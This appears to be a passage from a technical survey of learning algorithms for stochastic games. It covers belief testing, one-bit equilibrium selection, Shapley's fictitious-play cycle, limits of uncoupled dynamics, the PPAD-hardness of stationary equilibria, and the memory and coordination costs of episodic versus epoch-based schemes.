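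The theorem again covers weakly acyclic games. For any ε > 0, if the step sizes are small enough and T is large enough for the chosen α and R, the baseline strategies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late stage. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence with probability one, because with constant step sizes the Q-values never stop fluctuating, so a player can always make another mistake.

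In the simulation, two players with γ = 0.8 moved between a state with high payoffs and one with low payoffs. Matching the other player's action gave a higher immediate payoff in both states, but players left the low-payoff state with probability 0.9 if their actions differed and 0.25 if they matched. Each phase lasted a random number of stages between 5,000 and 15,000, and λ was 0.2. Of 500 trials, 26% were in equilibrium at the start, 62% after 10,000 stages and 98% after 40,000.

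The proof gives a much weaker guarantee. For this game, its lower bound on the chance of reaching equilibrium is about 0.2¹⁶, or 7 × 10⁻¹². To guarantee 98%, errors would have to be even rarer than that, and phases of a few thousand stages can't be shown to make them so rare. The bound counts only one route to equilibrium, in which all but one player keep their strategies at every opportunity to change them.

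### Beliefs that players test and redraw

Q-learning with pure strategies can't reach an equilibrium in games whose only equilibria are mixed. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) returns to smoothed best responses and obtains a result for general discounted games with any number of players. It extends a rule that Yang and Wu (2025) developed in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* for one-shot games played repeatedly.

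Each player holds a belief about every opponent's mixed action in every state. The beliefs lie on a finite grid, so all probabilities are multiples of 1/M. She plays the smoothed best response for the whole discounted game, which maximizes her expected discounted rewards plus τ times the entropy of her own choices at each stage. A phase, which Wang and Wu call an epoch, has four steps:

1. The game restarts from a fixed initial distribution, and everyone plays their current strategy for a set number of stages.
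2. Each player decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to test her belief against what she has observed.
3. If the test rejects her belief, she draws a new one at random, and every belief on the grid has a positive chance. If the belief passes, she still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where V is the discounted value she expects under her belief, f is a positive increasing function and ξ is a small number. In all other cases she keeps her belief.
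4. She switches to the smoothed best response to her belief.

Wang and Wu use a likelihood ratio to test whether the belief lies within a tolerance θ of the opponents' actual strategies in every state. They compare the fit of the best-fitting strategy overall with that of the best-fitting strategy within θ of the belief, and reject the belief if the difference is too large in any state. The phase must be long enough that errors are rarer than all players exploring at once.

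Players do not need to see each other's actions if they receive noisy signals that let them distinguish any two opposing strategies by trying suitable actions. In some games, a player's own payoff can serve as this signal. However, players must know the transition probabilities and their own rewards to compute their responses, and they must know how the signals depend on the actions to run the test.

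If every player's belief lies within θ of the truth, the strategies form an approximate stationary equilibrium. No player can gain more than

2Kθ + τ log n/(1 − γ)

by deviating, where n is the largest number of actions and K measures how sensitive values are to the opponents' strategies. The second term is the familiar smoothing error. With a fine enough grid, at least one such consistent combination of beliefs exists in every game, whatever the rewards.

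### Which equilibrium the players end up in

The main theorem identifies the combinations of beliefs that survive in the long run. They are exactly the consistent ones that maximize

minᵢ fᵢ(Vᵢ),

the transformed value of the least satisfied player. If all players use the same f, learning favours the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player does best.

Suppose one equilibrium is worth 5 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and another is worth 2 to each, with f(V) = V and ξ = 0.01. When both players test at the first equilibrium, player 2 explores with probability 0.01 and player 1 almost never explores. At the second, each explores with probability 0.0001. Players therefore leave the first equilibrium about 50 times as often as the second. If exploration is equally likely to lead to either equilibrium, they spend about 98% of their time at the second, although its total payoff is 4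 rather than 6.

The proof makes this comparison for all consistent combinations at once by ranking transitions according to the power of ξ in their probability. Exploration by one player is enough for play to leave an equilibrium. Wang and Wu assume that this player can then draw a belief whose smoothed response makes everyone's belief wrong. All players who test will probably reject their beliefs and redraw, after which play can reach any other equilibrium without further exploration. The hardest equilibrium to leave is therefore the one that maximizes the satisfaction of its least satisfied player.

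A player can steer learning towards the equilibrium it prefers by choosing an f that makes it harder to satisfy. Suppose player 1 uses f(V) = V/10 while player 2 keeps f(V) = V. The smallest transformed value is now 0.5 at the first equilibrium and 0.2 at the second, so learning favours the first, which player 1 prefers. The theorem takes the functions as given and doesn't address which ones self-interested players would choose.

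Wang and Wu apply the result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. They treat the last L public signals about output as the state, so firms can use stationary strategies to punish a firm that produces too much. Producing the competitive amount forever is still an equilibrium, but learning doesn't select it. If the firms are patient, remember enough signals and observe output accurately, the learning parameters can be set so that even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm makes under competition. Longer memory never lowers the selected minimum value, because firms can always ignore the extra signals.

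### What stochastic stability promises

The theorem guarantees stochastic stability. Each phase starts afresh, so the players' next beliefs depend only on their current ones and new random draws. For any fixed ξ above zero, the beliefs therefore form a Markov chain. The chain can reach every combination of beliefs, so each combination has a definite long-run frequency. A combination is stochastically stable if its frequency stays above zero as ξ goes to zero. A small enough ξ brings the share of phases that players spend in stable combinations as close to one as desired.

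At any fixed ξ, they leave every equilibrium infinitely often and return to every combination of beliefs, including those far from equilibrium. By contrast, Arslan and Yüksel's strongest result is convergence with probability one, which means that the baseline strategies eventually stop changing. Stochastic stability is closer to their result for phases of fixed length, which also allows occasional departures from equilibrium. This weaker guarantee is compatible with the known limits on uncoupled learning, in which players don't use each other's payoffs.

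Stochastic stability also does not guarantee that players reach the selected equilibrium within a reasonable time. If they first settle on an inferior equilibrium where the smallest transformed value is 10, and ξ = 0.01, the least satisfied player explores once in 10²⁰ tests. A larger ξ shortens the wait but weakens the selection. A smaller ξ also requires longer phases, because the tests must have a lower error rate.

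Finding any equilibrium can take a long time. If the opponent has two actions, the tolerance θ is 0.1 and the player draws new beliefs uniformly, a new belief falls within the tolerance in a given state with a probability of at most about 14%. With ten states, the probability that it does so in all of them is at most about three in a billion. Wang and Wu acknowledge that the scheme scales poorly and needs coordinated phases and restarts.

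### Choosing an equilibrium by one-bit messages

With explicit communication, players can select an equilibrium by other criteria. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), players try out pure stationary strategies at random and each broadcast one bit, "content" or "discontent". Players see the state, their own rewards and these messages. A player always announces discontent if she could gain more than her tolerance by deviating. Otherwise she announces content with probability ξ^(C − U), where U is her discounted payoff and C is an upper bound on it.

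The players randomize independently, so the probability that all of them are content is the product of these terms, with the exponents added together. One bit per player is therefore enough to rank equilibria by total payoff. With ξ = 0.5 and C = 5, the players in the earlier example jointly endorse the equilibrium worth 5 and 1 with probability 1/16, and the one worth 2 each with probability 1/64. They eventually commit to the strategies they have jointly endorsed most often, so they would choose the equilibrium that Wang and Wu's rule rejects. Designers can also give more weight to fairness by transforming payoffs before adding them.

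Kiremitci and colleagues report that, under mild conditions and apart from approximation errors, the expected loss of welfare relative to the best equilibrium within the players' tolerances grows at most logarithmically with time. The scheme needs at least one such pure equilibrium. It must also explore every joint strategy, and even a game with two players and three actions each in five states has 59,049 of them. The players must signal honestly, because a player could steer the choice towards her favourite equilibrium by announcing discontent with everything else.

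### Regret in games that restart

Long phases make the opponent predictable, but a player who only wants to do well on average can also revise her strategy after every short run of the game. *Provably Efficient Fictitious Play Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) takes this approach in two-player zero-sum games that restart after a fixed number of stages. Players hold their strategies fixed during a run, then shift probability towards actions with higher estimated values. They don't know the transition probabilities, so they add a bonus to the estimated values of actions they have rarely tried. As in other forms of fictitious play, they need to observe how the opponent plays.

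The guarantee bounds a player's regret, which is the difference between the total payoff the best single strategy would have earned against the strategies her opponent actually used and the total she received. After K runs, regret is at most of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. Average regret per run therefore tends to zero, and reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many runs. The bound includes what players lose while they are learning, which the guarantees for exploration phases and belief testing leave out.

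The result requires either that a single player controls the transitions or that each player controls only her own local state, as in Sayin's additive-reward product games. Both restrictions prevent the opponent's changing strategy from altering the transitions that a player controls. With local states, the opponent's changes affect only the player's rewards. With a single controller, the same is true for the controller. The other player solves only a one-shot problem in each state, and that problem matters more when the controller brings the game to that state more often.

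If both players follow the scheme, low regret also leads to an approximate equilibrium. Let V(π, ν) be player 1's expected payoff in one run when the players use strategies π and ν, and let πₖ and νₖ be the strategies in run k. When the two players' regrets are added, the payoffs they actually earned cancel, leaving

max over π of Σ V(π, νₖ) − min over ν of Σ V(πₖ, ν).

Dividing by K gives a bound on what either player could gain by deviating if each player picked one of their K past strategies at random before a run and kept to it. This bound shrinks like 1/√K. The bound applies to the mixture of past strategies, so the current strategies may keep cycling even as the mixture approaches equilibrium.

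## Games in which the guarantees fail or stop

A repeated game is a stochastic game with one state, so any scheme that reduces to fictitious play in that case fails wherever fictitious play does. In some repeated games, fictitious play cycles forever even though there is only one equilibrium. Smoothing can stop such a cycle, but only if the temperature is high enough for the game.

### Shapley's cycle

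Shapley published the best-known example in 1964. Two players each choose A, B or C. In one version of the game, player 1 earns 1 if the choices match, and player 2 earns 1 if her choice comes right after player 1's in the order A, B, C, A.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

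In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each earns 1/3 on average.

Suppose both players start with A. Player 2 would do better with B and switches to it. Player 1 then sees B increasingly often and switches to B too, so player 2 switches to C. Play passes through AA, AB, BB, BC, CC and CA, then returns to AA. Each run lasts longer than the one before, because new observations have to outweigh a longer record. Once the pattern is regular, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the last (the factor r satisfies r³ = r² + 1), so each full cycle of six runs takes about ten times as many rounds as the previous cycle. The share of rounds in which a player has chosen a given action keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

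Both players earn more than they would at equilibrium. The cycle skips the three cells where neither player earns anything, so one player or the other earns 1 in every round, and each player's average payoff stays between 0.41 and 0.59.

### What smoothing changes

With logit responses, the even split is the game's only Nash distribution at every temperature. Player 1 wants to match player 2, so her most likely action must also be player 2's. But player 2's most likely action must be the one that follows player 1's. Both conditions can hold only if all three actions are equally likely.

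Learning can settle there only if small deviations from the even split die out. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, derive a general formula for how strongly smoothed responses react to such deviations, and the reaction is inversely proportional to the temperature. In Shapley's game, a small shift in one player's estimated behaviour shifts the other's response by 1/(3τ) times as much. Player 2 tries to stay one step ahead, so a deviation that passes through both responses comes back rotated by a third of the cycle, or 60 degrees per response. Only half of the reaction, cos 60°, reinforces the original deviation. In the time of the differential equation, deviations therefore grow at the rate

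1/(6τ) − 1.

If τ is below 1/6, this rate is positive and the estimates never converge. If τ is above 1/6, the rate is negative and estimates near the even split return to it. If τ is above 1/2, any change in an estimate produces a smaller change in the response to it, so learning converges from any starting point.

A little randomness is enough to stop this cycle. At the threshold, τ = 1/6, a player who is certain of her opponent's action still chooses the best reply 99.5% of the time. But convergence is slow near the threshold. At τ = 0.2, deviations shrink like n^(−1/6), where n is the number of rounds, so halving them takes 64 times as many rounds.

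Letting the players learn at different speeds, as Leslie and Collins did, also helps, though the players must agree on who learns slowly. Suppose player 2's estimates change ever more slowly relative to player 1's. A deviation then passes through both players' responses before player 2's estimates move noticeably, so it comes back rotated by 120 degrees. Since cos 120° is negative, the reaction opposes the deviation, and the even split is stable at every temperature.

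In a stochastic game, a single state with Shapley's payoffs as its rewards can disrupt learning elsewhere. With nearly exact best responses, the value player 1 assigns to that state at the last stage of an epoch or episode keeps swinging between about 0.41 and 0.59. The payoffs of the stage games one step earlier therefore keep changing, so learning backwards from the end fails at its first step.

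### Two actions are enough when there are two states

Shapley's example needs three actions per player. With two actions each, fictitious play in a repeated game converges if the players break ties suitably. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* adds that any way of breaking ties works if the game has the "diagonal property", meaning that each player's gain from switching actions depends on the opponent's action.

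A second state removes this guarantee. Schoenmakers and colleagues found a two-player game with two states and two actions per player in each state in which their version of fictitious play doesn't converge, even though the game has only one stationary equilibrium. This may be partly because each player now has four pure stationary strategies instead of two. The players are in effect choosing from a four-by-four table, where cycles like Shapley's are possible.

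A player's expected payoff is linear in her own mixed action in a repeated game, but generally not in a stochastic game, where changing the probabilities in one state also changes how often play returns to it. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, show that with discount factor γ, the departure from linearity is limited if a player changes her behaviour in only one state. Moving a fraction θ of the way to a better mixed action there yields between (1 − γ)θ and θ/(1 − γ) times the full gain. If she changes her behaviour in several states at once, her payoff may fall on the way to a better strategy.

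The example from Schoenmakers and colleagues uses time-averaged payoffs, so it doesn't show that the discounted or smoothed schemes would fail in the same game.

### Rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs

These failures raise the question of whether a better learning rule could converge in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a large class of rules can't. In their model, player i's mixed action changes in continuous time according to

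dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x lists everyone's current mixed actions and uᵢ is player i's own payoff function. Such a rule is uncoupled, because the other players' payoffs don't appear in it. They also require Fᵢ to be continuously differentiable and small deviations from equilibrium to die out exponentially. No uncoupled rule of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium.

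The reason is easiest to see at an equilibrium where everyone randomizes over all their actions. Player 1 is indifferent between her actions, so any nearby mixed action is also a best reply. We can change only the other players' payoffs so that this nearby action and the others' original mixed actions form the unique equilibrium. Player 1's rule must leave her mixed action unchanged there too. Since the rule doesn't depend on the others' payoffs, it must also leave her mixed action unchanged at each of these nearby points in the original game. Her own mixed action therefore has no effect on its rate of change near equilibrium, and the same is true of the other players.

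The matrix of derivatives that describes motion near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Deviations would die out exponentially only if every eigenvalue had a negative real part, but then the sum would be negative.

Many of the schemes for stochastic games are uncoupled in this sense, including two-timescale fictitious play with separate values, the schemes with growing epochs and fixed episodes, and the other payoff-based schemes. Sayin cites the theorem as the reason episodic Q-learning may not converge in general. Baudin and Laraki's scheme is not fully uncoupled, because players must include each other's smoothing terms in their values.

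However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to any of these schemes. Exact best responses change discontinuously, so they violate the smoothness condition. Smoothed responses at a fixed temperature lead to a Nash distribution, which is usually not an exact Nash equilibrium. At high enough temperatures they converge in every repeated game, though the limit may be a poor approximation to equilibrium. Shapley's game is more direct evidence that smoothed fictitious play has no universal guarantee at low temperatures.

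Players can avoid the limits set by the theorem if they experiment at random and remember past play. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that, in games with a pure equilibrium, uncoupled players can find one with probability one by remembering only the last two rounds. For example, a player can repeat her action if nobody changed actions between those two rounds and hers was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. Once everyone has played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes actions again. The schemes that hold strategies fixed for a whole phase also rely on random revisions, which is how some of them obtain results for general games.

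### Mixed equilibria that depend on the form of smoothing

So and Ma study which mixed equilibria smoothed play can approach in repeated games with any number of players. In their model, players know each other's current mixed actions, and in each round they move a fraction η of the way towards their smoothed best responses. The smoothing term, which they call a regularizer, can be entropy or another suitable function.

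Near an equilibrium where everyone randomizes over all their actions, the matrix H⁻¹J/τ gives the players' reaction to a small deviation, where τ is the temperature. J describes how each player's incentives change with the others' mixed actions, and H describes the curvature of the smoothing terms. A player's incentives don't depend on her own mixed action, so J has zeros on its diagonal and the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J sum to zero. Unless they are all purely imaginary, one of them has a positive real part ρ, and the equilibrium becomes unstable when τ falls below ρ. In Shapley's game with logit responses, ρ is 1/6.

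So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every possible H. If an equilibrium lacks this property, some regularizer makes smoothed play unstable around it at all sufficiently low temperatures, whatever the value of η. Play may still converge with another regularizer. For two players, the instability result is close to Hofbauer and Hopkins's converse result about rescaled zero-sum games.

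If an equilibrium is unique and every nearby combination of mixed actions has the same eigenvalue property, smoothed play that starts close enough converges with any regularizer. The step η must be at most τ²/(2(τ² + W²)), where W depends on the game. At low temperatures, cutting τ tenfold therefore lowers this limit about a hundredfold.

At equilibria that pass this stronger test, once we remove the parts of each player's payoff that she can't influence, no small joint change of strategy makes everyone better off. Shapley's equilibrium lacks this property. If player 1 always chose A and player 2 tossed a coin between A and B, each would earn 1/2 instead of 1/3, and even a small shift toward those strategies would help both. Learning can still lead to bad outcomes, because a pure equilibrium can be stable and leave everyone worse off than another outcome would, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

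### Why stationary equilibria are hard to compute

The guarantee for fixed-length episodes seems to conflict with results from complexity theory on turn-based games, in which the action of one player in each state, the controller, determines everyone's rewards and the next state. The controller's own reward is a potential function for the state's reward game. If she changes her action, the potential changes by the same amount as her reward, and if the other player changes hers, neither player's reward changes. Every state therefore has a single controller and a reward game that is a potential game, which is enough for the fixed-episode theorem when there are two players.

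But Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding stationary equilibria in these games is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution because, in a certain kind of graph, a line with one end must have another. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding that solution. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class.

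They prove that for some constant ε > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find stationary strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever the starting state. This holds even with two players and γ = 1/2. If the strategies need to work only for a given distribution of starting states, their unconditional proof covers ε that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of states. Hardness at a constant ε in this case depends on an unproved conjecture.

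Jin and colleagues independently proved hardness for turn-based games with many players, each controlling one state, and left the two-player case open. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, later showed that the two-player problem is hard for every ε below about 0.0006, when rewards and payoffs are both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also proved that the problem of finding an exact equilibrium with two players is in PPAD. Some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, even though all the numbers that define these games are rational.

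Hardness is easy to show for general stochastic games, because a one-state game is a one-shot game, and finding Nash equilibria of one-shot games is PPAD-hard. Garrido-Merchán notes that this argument doesn't carry over to turn-based games. In a turn-based game with one state, only one player acts, and she picks her favourite action.

The hardness proofs instead build logical circuits out of states. A high probability of a given action in a state represents true, a low probability represents false, and the players' incentives make each state behave like a gate. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses a particularly simple NOT gate. The controller can either move to an input state, which is worth at least 0.70 to her if the input is true and at most 0.30 if it is false, or take a guaranteed payoff of 0.5. She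 takes the guaranteed payoff, which represents true, only if the input is false. The circuit can contain loops, so finding an equilibrium means finding mutually consistent values for all the gates.

Farina and colleagues' result also shows that having the same controller in every state doesn't make stationary solutions easy to find. With arbitrary rewards, even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find if the players' actions are recommended by a new shared random draw at each stage that depends only on the current state. Efficient methods exist for finding coarse correlated equilibria in one-shot games, and in stochastic games if the recommendations can depend on time as well as the state.

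### Why learning in episodes doesn't contradict this

The hardness results concern strategies that depend only on the state, while the strategies learned in episodes also depend on the substage. In an episode, each choice depends only on values at later substages, so the gates never form a loop. Finding an exact equilibrium of the M-stage game takes one comparison of the controller's actions for each state and substage. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 1/2, repeating the equilibrium of an 11-stage game leaves an error of less than 0.0005, which is below Hansen and Nie's threshold for stationary strategies.

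A small game shows how different the two kinds of strategy can be. Hansen and Nie cite a turn-based example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each player controls one state and the only stationary equilibrium is mixed. The following rewards produce such a game with γ = 3/4, where each state's controller either keeps the game in that state or sends it to the other.

| State and controller | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
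|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, player 1 | Send | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 |

Among stationary strategies, player 1 prefers to send if player 2 sends less than 5/12 of the time, and player 2 prefers to send if player 1 sends more than 2/3 of the time. If player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, but then player 1 should keep. Player 2 should then keep as well, which makes player 1 prefer to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

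Working backwards from the end of an episode gives pure strategies instead.

| Stages left after the current one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in state 1 | Keep | Send | Send | Keep | Keep |
| Player 2 in state 2 | Keep | Keep | Send | Send | Keep |

With more stages left, this pattern repeats every five stages, so the strategies don't approach a stationary pair however long the episode is. At low temperatures, episodic Q-learning converges to nearly this pattern. If M is a multiple of five, the pattern also continues unbroken from one episode to the next, and without smoothing it is an exact equilibrium of the infinite game.

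Averaging over the substages doesn't recover the stationary equilibrium. Each player sends at two of the five substages, but if both sent with probability 0.4 at every stage, player 1 would gain by always sending and player 2 by always keeping. Episodic strategies are stationary only when M = 1, and then both players ignore the future and always keep. Starting in state 1, player 1 then earns 1 per stage, although sending once would earn her a discounted average of 2.25 per stage.

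The theorem also requires that play can get from any state to any other, but this requirement doesn't account for the conflict. Adding a small chance of jumping to a random state at every stage gives any game this property. If that chance is small enough, the payoffs change too little to affect the hardness result for a constant ε.

Even a theorem about convergence to stationary strategies wouldn't contradict PPAD-hardness unless it also guaranteed fast convergence, which the fixed-episode theorem doesn't. The hardness results make it unlikely that any learning rule with polynomial-time updates comes close to a stationary equilibrium in every turn-based game within a polynomial number of stages, because such a rule would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

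## Coordination and memory costs compared

Sayin recommends episodes of fixed length over growing epochs partly because they "reduce the coordination and memory burden on the agents". Fixed-length episodes save a great deal of memory, but most of the saving comes from capping the length of a block, which players could also do with smoothed fictitious play. They reduce the coordination burden less. Players no longer need to know how long the game has lasted, but they still have to begin their episodes together.

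### What players store

Sayin gives no figures, so the counts below are calculated from the published algorithms. The example has two players with five actions each, ten states and a million stages of play.

With growing epochs, a player stores 32 numbers for each state and each distance from the end of the epoch: 5 for her belief, 25 for her payoff table, a value and a visit count. A million stages contain 1,413 complete epochs, so she needs entries for 1,413 distances, or about 452,000 numbers across all states. The total grows with the square root of the number of stages and exceeds 1.4 million after ten million stages.

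With episodes of 20 stages, a Q-learner stores 7 numbers for each state and substage: five Q-values, a value and a count. The total is 1,400 numbers however long the game lasts, a 323-fold reduction. Players who capped their epochs at 20 stages but kept smoothed fictitious play would need 6,400. The cap therefore reduces memory by a factor of about 71, and switching to a rule that doesn't model the opponent reduces it by a further factor of 4.6.

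Even the factor of 4.6 comes mostly from the payoff table. A player who knows the game could recompute the table as needed instead of storing a running average, and the convergence proof would still hold. She would then keep 7 numbers for each state and substage, the same as a Q-learner. She would also need one copy of the model, which the counts above leave out. The model has 250 rewards and 2,500 transition probabilities, bringing her total to 4,150 numbers. Q-learning's only remaining advantage would be that it needs no model.

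Sayin had already considered a cap in 2022, listing finite memory among several directions for future research, and warned that it "can only guarantee convergence to a neighborhood of Nash distribution". The paper did not say how large the neighbourhood would be. The 2023 error bound largely fills this gap, because it applies to any episodic strategies that are nearly in equilibrium within the M-stage game, however the players learned them. The backward induction also works in blocks of 20 stages, as long as play keeps reaching every state at every substage. Capped smoothed fictitious play should therefore have essentially the same guarantee as episodic Q-learning.

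Stationary strategies need far less memory than either. Two-timescale fictitious play, smoothed or not, stores the same 32 numbers just once for each state, 320 in all. Decentralized Q-learning stores 70. Episodes of M stages require M times as much memory as the corresponding stationary scheme, so they save memory only relative to growing epochs. Patient players need long episodes. At γ = 0.99, the 320-stage episodes that make smoothing the larger source of error would require storing 22,400 numbers.

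### How much practice each entry gets

A player who distinguishes more stage games encounters each one less often. The table assumes that play divides evenly among the ten states.

| Scheme | Numbers stored | Visits to each stage game |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed fictitious play, growing epochs | 452,160 | 141 at most |
| Smoothed fictitious play, episodes of 20 | 6,400 | 5,000 |
| Q-learning, episodes of 20 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
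| Two-timescale fictitious play, stationary | 320 | 100,000 |
| Decentralized Q-learning, stationary | 70 | 100,000 |

In growing epochs, only the stage games at the end of an epoch get 141 visits, and the average over all distances is 71. To reach 5,000 visits even at the last stage, players would need 50,000 epochs, or 1.25 billion stages, and each would by then be storing 16 million numbers.

Fixed episodes lose this advantage if they are long. Over K stages, players encounter each distance K/M times in fixed episodes of length M, and the shortest distances about √(2K) times in growing epochs. These counts are equal when M = √(K/2), which is about 707 for a million stages.

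A Q-learner also learns less from each visit. In fictitious play, one visit updates the payoffs of all 25 action pairs, while a Q-learner updates only the action she played. Over her 5,000 visits, each action gets 1,000 updates on average, but actions with low estimated values get far fewer under the logit rule.

A stationary scheme has not necessarily learned more after 100,000 visits, because its values feed back into themselves. With γ = 0.9 and value steps of 1/(1 + c), about 30% of an initial error common to all payoff estimates still remains at that point. Players in an episodic scheme don't have to update their values slowly, so they can use much larger steps, such as c^(−0.6), and forget early errors sooner.

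### What players must agree on

With growing epochs, players must share a count of all stages since the start, because that count determines the current epoch and the position within it. With fixed episodes, players need to agree only on M and on where an episode begins. A player whose count is wrong by a multiple of M does no harm, and one who joins late needs to learn only the current substage. If episodes are weeks or years, players can get all this information from a calendar.

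Sayin acknowledged in 2022 that "there is an implicit assumption that players are coordinated" and left relaxing it to future research. The 2023 scheme still relies on this assumption because its backward induction requires a last substage at which both players care only about immediate rewards. If their clocks are one stage apart, no such substage exists, because one player's last substage coincides with the other's first.

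The earlier keep-or-send game with two controllers shows what can then go wrong. Each controller earns 1 by keeping and nothing by sending. Player 1 also earns 3 when player 2 keeps, and player 2 earns 3 when player 1 sends. The discount factor is 3/4.

Let M = 2. If the clocks agree, both players keep at the last substage, while at the first substage player 1 sends and player 2 keeps. Backward induction solves this problem easily, and the players learn the solution at low temperatures.

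When player 2's clock is shifted by one stage, her first substage comes right after player 1's. At player 1's first substage, keeping is worth 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Sending is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 if player 2 then keeps and nothing if she sends. Player 2 faces the same values at her own first substage, except that sending is worth 2.25 only if player 1 sends the game straight back. Player 1 therefore prefers to send only if player 2 keeps, while player 2 prefers to send only if player 1 sends, so no pair of pure choices satisfies both.

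With logit responses at τ = 0.1, only one pair of mixed choices is consistent, in which player 1 sends about 71% of the time and player 2 about 18%. Learning doesn't settle there because, with step sizes of 1/(c + 1), small deviations grow roughly like n^0.4 over n stages. Fixed episodes thus help players synchronize, but don't protect them if they fail to.

A shifted clock causes a second problem in zero-sum games where both players influence the transitions. At any stage, one player adds up rewards over a longer horizon than the other, so their values for the next state don't sum to zero. The stage games may therefore not become zero-sum, even in the limit.

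Growing epochs may still work when the gap between the players is exactly one stage. The slower player's last stage then always falls on the faster player's first stage, where the faster player gives the same untrained response every time. The slower player can learn to reply to that response, and the induction can continue if each state has a single controller. With a gap of two stages, the faster player's second response already depends on what the slower player did before, so the argument is circular again.

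Sayin also mentions a receding horizon as a research topic. If this means that players always act as though M stages remained, they would need no common clock. But they would never act as though fewer stages remained, so they would have no direct observations for learning the values their plans depend on.

### Agreements in the other schemes

Stationary schemes that update throughout play need no timetable. Many of them base their step sizes on the number of visits to a state, which both players can see. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, the step sizes depend on the stage number instead, but a miscount of a few stages changes them by a fraction that goes to zero as play continues. Sayin and colleagues point out that players using decentralized Q-learning don't need to know that the game is zero-sum. The players still have to follow compatible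 step-size schedules, as in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*.

Baudin and Laraki's players coordinate through agreement about payoffs instead of a clock. They need matching smoothing terms and, in zero-sum games, matching initial values. They also need to lower the value step β together once the total gain still available from better responses is small enough. Players who know the game compute the same total, so they can lower β at the same moment without exchanging messages. Players who estimate rewards from their own noisy data get slightly different totals, so one may lower β before the other.

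Phase-based schemes originally required players to share phase boundaries. An earlier heuristic argument was that inertia would make up for unsynchronized phases. Yongacoglu and colleagues found two gaps in this argument: inertia affects how often players enter equilibrium as well as how often they leave, and shrinking step sizes make outdated estimates slow to correct.

Their constant step sizes close the second gap, and they expect the same approach to work for phase-based schemes in teams and symmetric games. Players still need some agreement, because the minimum phase length depends on everyone's step sizes and on the ratio between the longest and shortest phases. The approach doesn't directly apply to episodes, where players revise their strategies at every stage, so no player has a period in which the others' strategies stay fixed.

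Wang and Wu's scheme requires the most outside help, since the players must start each phase together and the game must restart for every run. In their application to firms that remember the last L signals, incomplete histories occur only in the first L stages of a run. Even a long run therefore provides too little data about them, so each phase must contain many runs. Kiremitci and colleagues' scheme requires an explicit channel for its one-bit messages.

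### The games credited to the 2022 theorem

Sayin states in the 2023 paper that the growing-epoch scheme converges in every class of game that the fixed-episode theorem covers. However, the paper credits the 2022 theorem with three cases that the theorem does not cover. The theorem requires a single controller in each state, rewards that are either zero-sum or identical, and discount factors below 1.

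The first is shared control of the transitions in zero-sum or identical-interest games with equal discount factors, which follows from the same induction.

The second case replaces identical rewards with a potential game, still with one controller in each state. Suppose player 1 is the controller and Φ(a, b) is the potential. The limiting stage-game payoffs can then be written as

Q¹(a, b) = Φ(a, b) + g₁(a) + h₁(b),

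Q²(a, b) = Φ(a, b) + g₂(a) + h₂(a),

where gᵢ(a) is player i's discounted value of the next state and hᵢ is a part of her reward that she can't influence. Player 2 can't influence g₂(a) either, so replacing it with g₁(a) leaves her choices unchanged. Both players then have the incentives of a potential game with potential Φ(a, b) + g₁(a). The 2022 proof therefore extends to this case, with the same requirement that smoothing keep the Nash distributions isolated.

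In the third case, time-averaged payoffs, only part of the result carries over. At any fixed distance, the induction involves finitely many stages and doesn't require a discount factor below 1, so the beliefs still converge. But the players' behaviour need not be nearly optimal in the infinite game. In the two-state game where long episodes fail, player 1 could still gain about 1/2 per stage however long the epochs become.

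The 2022 theorem is broader in one respect, since it allows more than two players when rewards are identical, while the fixed-episode theorem covers only two.

### The schemes side by side

Few of the schemes have a known convergence rate. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) calls the finite-time complexity of decentralized Q-learning "completely unknown". The paper achieves errors of order 1/k after k steps for a class of two-timescale processes, and leaves open whether its technique could also yield a rate for decentralized Q-learning.

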